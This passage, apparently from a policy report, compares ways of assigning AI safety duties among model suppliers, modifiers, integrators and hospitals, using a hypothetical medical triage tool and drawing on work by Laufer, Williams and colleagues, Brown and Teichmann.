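- **Customers pay for safety.** If hospitals can't tell a safe tool from an unsafe one, neither company earns much from safety work. There would then be little voluntary effort for a weak rule to reduce, and also less profit to gain from rules for both.
- **C can replace B's work.** In the equations, C can make up for anything B leaves out, at a price. In reality, C can't repair a hosted model whose weights it has never had.
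- **C's product matters to B.** If B has 10,000 customers and only a few make medical tools, B is unlikely to neglect its model because of a rule for medical tools. The effect should be stronger for rules that cover most of B's customers.
- **The regulator can measure safety.** It would also need to know how safe products would be without the rule, because otherwise it can't tell whether its standard is too weak.

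The model doesn't fit A well either. A gives its encoder away and gets no share of the revenue, so in this model it already has no financial reason to do safety work, and a rule for C couldn't make it do less.

Laufer acknowledges that the model doesn't measure the effects of any existing law. It shows that regulating only integrators could make products less safe, but nobody has yet shown that this has happened.

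### Rules for companies that modify models

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) assume that governments will regulate the makers of base models, and ask what to do about companies that then change those models. A company like C could remove safeguards that the law required B to build in, or make the model more capable of something dangerous. They cite research in which techniques applied after the original training often improved benchmark results more than using five times the training compute would have, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

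They compare three options.

**Direct duties for modifiers.** The law could require C to register, update B's documentation, test the modified model and report incidents. A regulator could then act directly against a dangerous modification instead of relying on B, and well-meaning companies would know what they have to do. But there are many modifiers. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows modifications, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Small companies might leave the market or ignore the rules, and regulators and safety experts would have less time for each case. C may also lack the access to B's model that it needs to find the risks.

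**Duties for the original developer.** The law could instead require B to test how modifications might make its model more dangerous, check who its customers are, monitor fine-tuning and block certain changes. This keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on what several large developers already do. But B can't predict every modification, and most of these measures are impractical once anyone can download a model. If B is responsible for everything its customers do, it may forbid useful changes or keep customers' data (including patients' notes, in C's case) for longer to monitor them. If a ban on certain training data covered only the parent company, a developer could also avoid it by having a subsidiary do the fine-tuning.

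**Guidance or clearer liability rules.** A government can publish voluntary guidance without a new statute and test it before making any of it compulsory. Courts may use guidance to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Liability law can cover risks that nobody foresaw, and it imposes costs only where harm has occurred. But companies can ignore guidance, victims often can't get the evidence they need, and the law develops slowly.

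Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and, when governments regulate original developers, requiring those developers to consider modifications to their models. They say governments should also monitor those who modify models, and regulate some of them directly if enough harm occurs. They suggest limiting direct regulation to companies that modify an already regulated model and either knowingly weaken its safeguards significantly or have other reasons to think they may have created an unacceptable risk. Such a company would register and show either that its changes don't raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that it has dealt with the risk.

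It isn't clear whether this would cover C. Its changes to A's encoder probably wouldn't count, because the encoder is unlikely to be a regulated model. C also didn't knowingly weaken the safeguards in B's model. But one suggested warning sign is that a modified model has become much better at tasks in high-risk fields, which is what C wanted from fine-tuning. A regulator would have to decide whether getting better at triage counts as a danger.

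Waiting for evidence of harm has a drawback too. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modification caused harm, and they think one reason may be that the link is hard to prove. If incident reports don't record which model a product used and who modified it, the evidence might never appear, even if modifications cause a lot of harm. Registration and incident reporting would therefore be useful before any stricter duties are imposed.

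### Two sets of principles

Instead of choosing one company for everything, a legislature could divide the work task by task. Brown offers four principles for this:

- transparency: what information each company can provide
- incentivisation: who has, or could have, the best reasons to act
- efficacy: who can act most effectively
- accountability: what contracts can assign, and where they fall short

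In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) proposes that a company's duties should grow with four factors: its control over the system, its ability to foresee the harm, the benefit it gets from the product, and its capability, meaning its skills, resources and technical access.

The two sets overlap considerably, because Brown's "efficacy" largely matches Teichmann's "control" and "capability". Brown puts more weight on information and contracts, while Teichmann adds that whoever profits should help to pay, much like the rule that polluters pay for pollution. The table shows both sets applied to the triage tool.

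| Task | Brown's principles | Teichmann's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Adding photographs of dark skin to the encoder's training set | A, the only company that can change the set | A by control; C and D by benefit, since A earns nothing |
| Making B's hosted model handle short notes better | Mainly B, which controls the model | B for the repair; C for foreseeing that nurses write short notes |
| Testing the finished ranks on emergency patients | C, which is closest to the use, with information from A and B | C for the tool; D for checking it on its own patients |
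| Preventing staff from trusting the ranks too much | D, with instructions from C | D, which can foresee the problem and train its staff |

The efficacy and benefit principles give the same result for the last two tasks and differ most over A. Efficacy assigns responsibility to A whether or not A makes money. The benefit principle assigns it to the companies that do make money, even though neither C nor D can change A's training set. Teichmann doesn't rank his principles, so they can't settle this case. One solution would be for A to improve the encoder and for the companies that profit from it to pay.

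Both authors also think that developers should have fewer duties once they release a model openly, because they can no longer control what others do with it. That is reasonable for duties to monitor and block misuse. But open release is a poor reason to excuse A from describing its training photographs, because A had full control over which ones it used.

### The case for regulating only uses

In 2023, Brown reported that Google had told the European Commission that general-purpose systems are "not themselves high-risk". Microsoft argued that regulating them would hurt start-ups and other small companies. Both companies sell such models, so they had an interest in the outcome. The UK government also focused on products and services that contain AI, and relied on existing regulators for fields such as health and finance. Schnurr's proposal in the 2026 debate to let suppliers exclude high-risk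 uses is close to this position, although he would keep duties for suppliers that knowingly take part in such uses.

The best argument for this approach is that a model's risks depend on what people do with it. B's model might rank emergency patients in one product and summarise meetings in another. A medical regulator can recognise a missed emergency, so it can judge C's tool by its results without defining a safe language model. Strict rules for C also put pressure on B, because C will look for a model that helps it meet them. In the numerical example, a strict standard for C's product was enough by itself to reach a safety level of 1.00.

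This works best if C can choose between suppliers and test what matters. It works badly if every available encoder has the same weakness, or if B can refuse to answer C's questions because C is a small customer. It is also inefficient if hundreds of companies have to correct the same fault separately.

### The case for starting with models

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that the government should consider licensing or registering models above a certain level of capability. He wanted to leave less capable models alone, including those from small start-ups and open-source developers. He didn't say where the threshold should be, or whether OpenAI's own products would be above it. Williams and colleagues also think it sensible to start by regulating the original developers, and would add direct duties for modifiers only where those duties prove necessary.

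A small number of companies make the most capable models, and they have the money and staff to test them. If a company fixes a fault in its model, every product that uses the model can benefit. Regulators can also supervise a few dozen developers much more closely than tens of thousands of integrators. The numerical example gives some support for regulating suppliers, since a standard for B alone raised final safety from 0.50 to 0.75, although B earned less and C earned more.

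In the triage patient's case, a threshold designed for the most capable models would almost certainly leave out A's encoder, and even a perfect model from B couldn't prevent C from choosing a bad cut-off. Starting with models makes more sense for dangers that come from a model's general abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, than for mistakes in one particular use.

### The case for duties on both sides

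Access Now and other civil society groups argued in 2022 that moving all the duties to the companies that use general-purpose systems would make the systems less safe, because these companies often lack the skills and access to change them. But the groups thought the same companies were best placed to arrange human oversight and test the systems for a specific use. Laufer and Teichmann each argued in 2026 for duties on both suppliers and integrators, Laufer because of how companies respond to each other's duties and Teichmann because different companies control different parts of the system.

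The strongest reason to share duties is that A, B and C can each do work that the others can't. Assigning duties to all three can also make each company more confident that its own work won't be wasted.

Each company may rely on the others to prevent harm. Brown cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners who readily acknowledged possible harms but nearly always thought dealing with them was someone else's job. A law that made every company "responsible for safety" could encourage this attitude. A better law would give each company a specific task, such as publishing the make-up of a training set or testing the finished tool by skin tone, so that a regulator could tell which company had failed.

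Shared duties also require more from the regulator, which has to set at least two standards. B may leave if its standard is too high, and may still do no more than that standard requires if C's is too low. Shared duties still seem the best choice for the triage tool. The case for them depends mostly on what each company can do, which is easier to establish than how much each would invest.

### Small firms, open models and suppliers that leave

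Compliance costs a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one. Williams and colleagues warn that heavy duties could drive start-ups out and leave the market to a few large firms. This risk justifies keeping paperwork simple for small companies, but it is a poor reason to exempt large suppliers, because somebody still has to do the work. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, disagreed with Microsoft's claim that regulating general-purpose systems would hurt such companies. In the numerical example, applying the weak standard to C alone cut C's profit by almost four-fifths and slightly increased B's.

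If the law required A, an open-source developer, to monitor users it doesn't know, A would probably stop publishing, and outside researchers would lose the chance to inspect its work. Legislators can avoid this by giving A only duties that it can complete before release. For example, A could state where its images came from, which groups it tested and which it didn't. A sentence such as "We did not test performance by skin tone" takes little effort to write, and C could use it to decide what to test. Teichmann warns that an exemption for open models can be too broad as well as too narrow, since powerful models would escape the rules if a permissive licence were enough to qualify. Legislators could therefore require disclosure for all widely used models, but make any requirement for expensive tests depend on how capable the model is or whether its developer makes money from it.

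Suppliers might also respond to new duties by refusing to serve hospitals. Schnurr raises this concern about the AI Act, and Williams and colleagues expect that some developers would ban all modifications if they were held responsible for them. In the numerical example, if the minimum for B's model rose from 0.50 to 0.80, B would lose money at an equal split of the revenue and would drop out. If C gave B 70% of the revenue, both would make a profit and B would stay. Suppliers are less likely to leave if they can charge more for high-risk uses and know in advance what the law will require of them. Some may leave anyway, and those that remain might charge hospitals a high price. Before adopting a strict standard for suppliers, a legislature should find out how many of them would still sell to companies like C.
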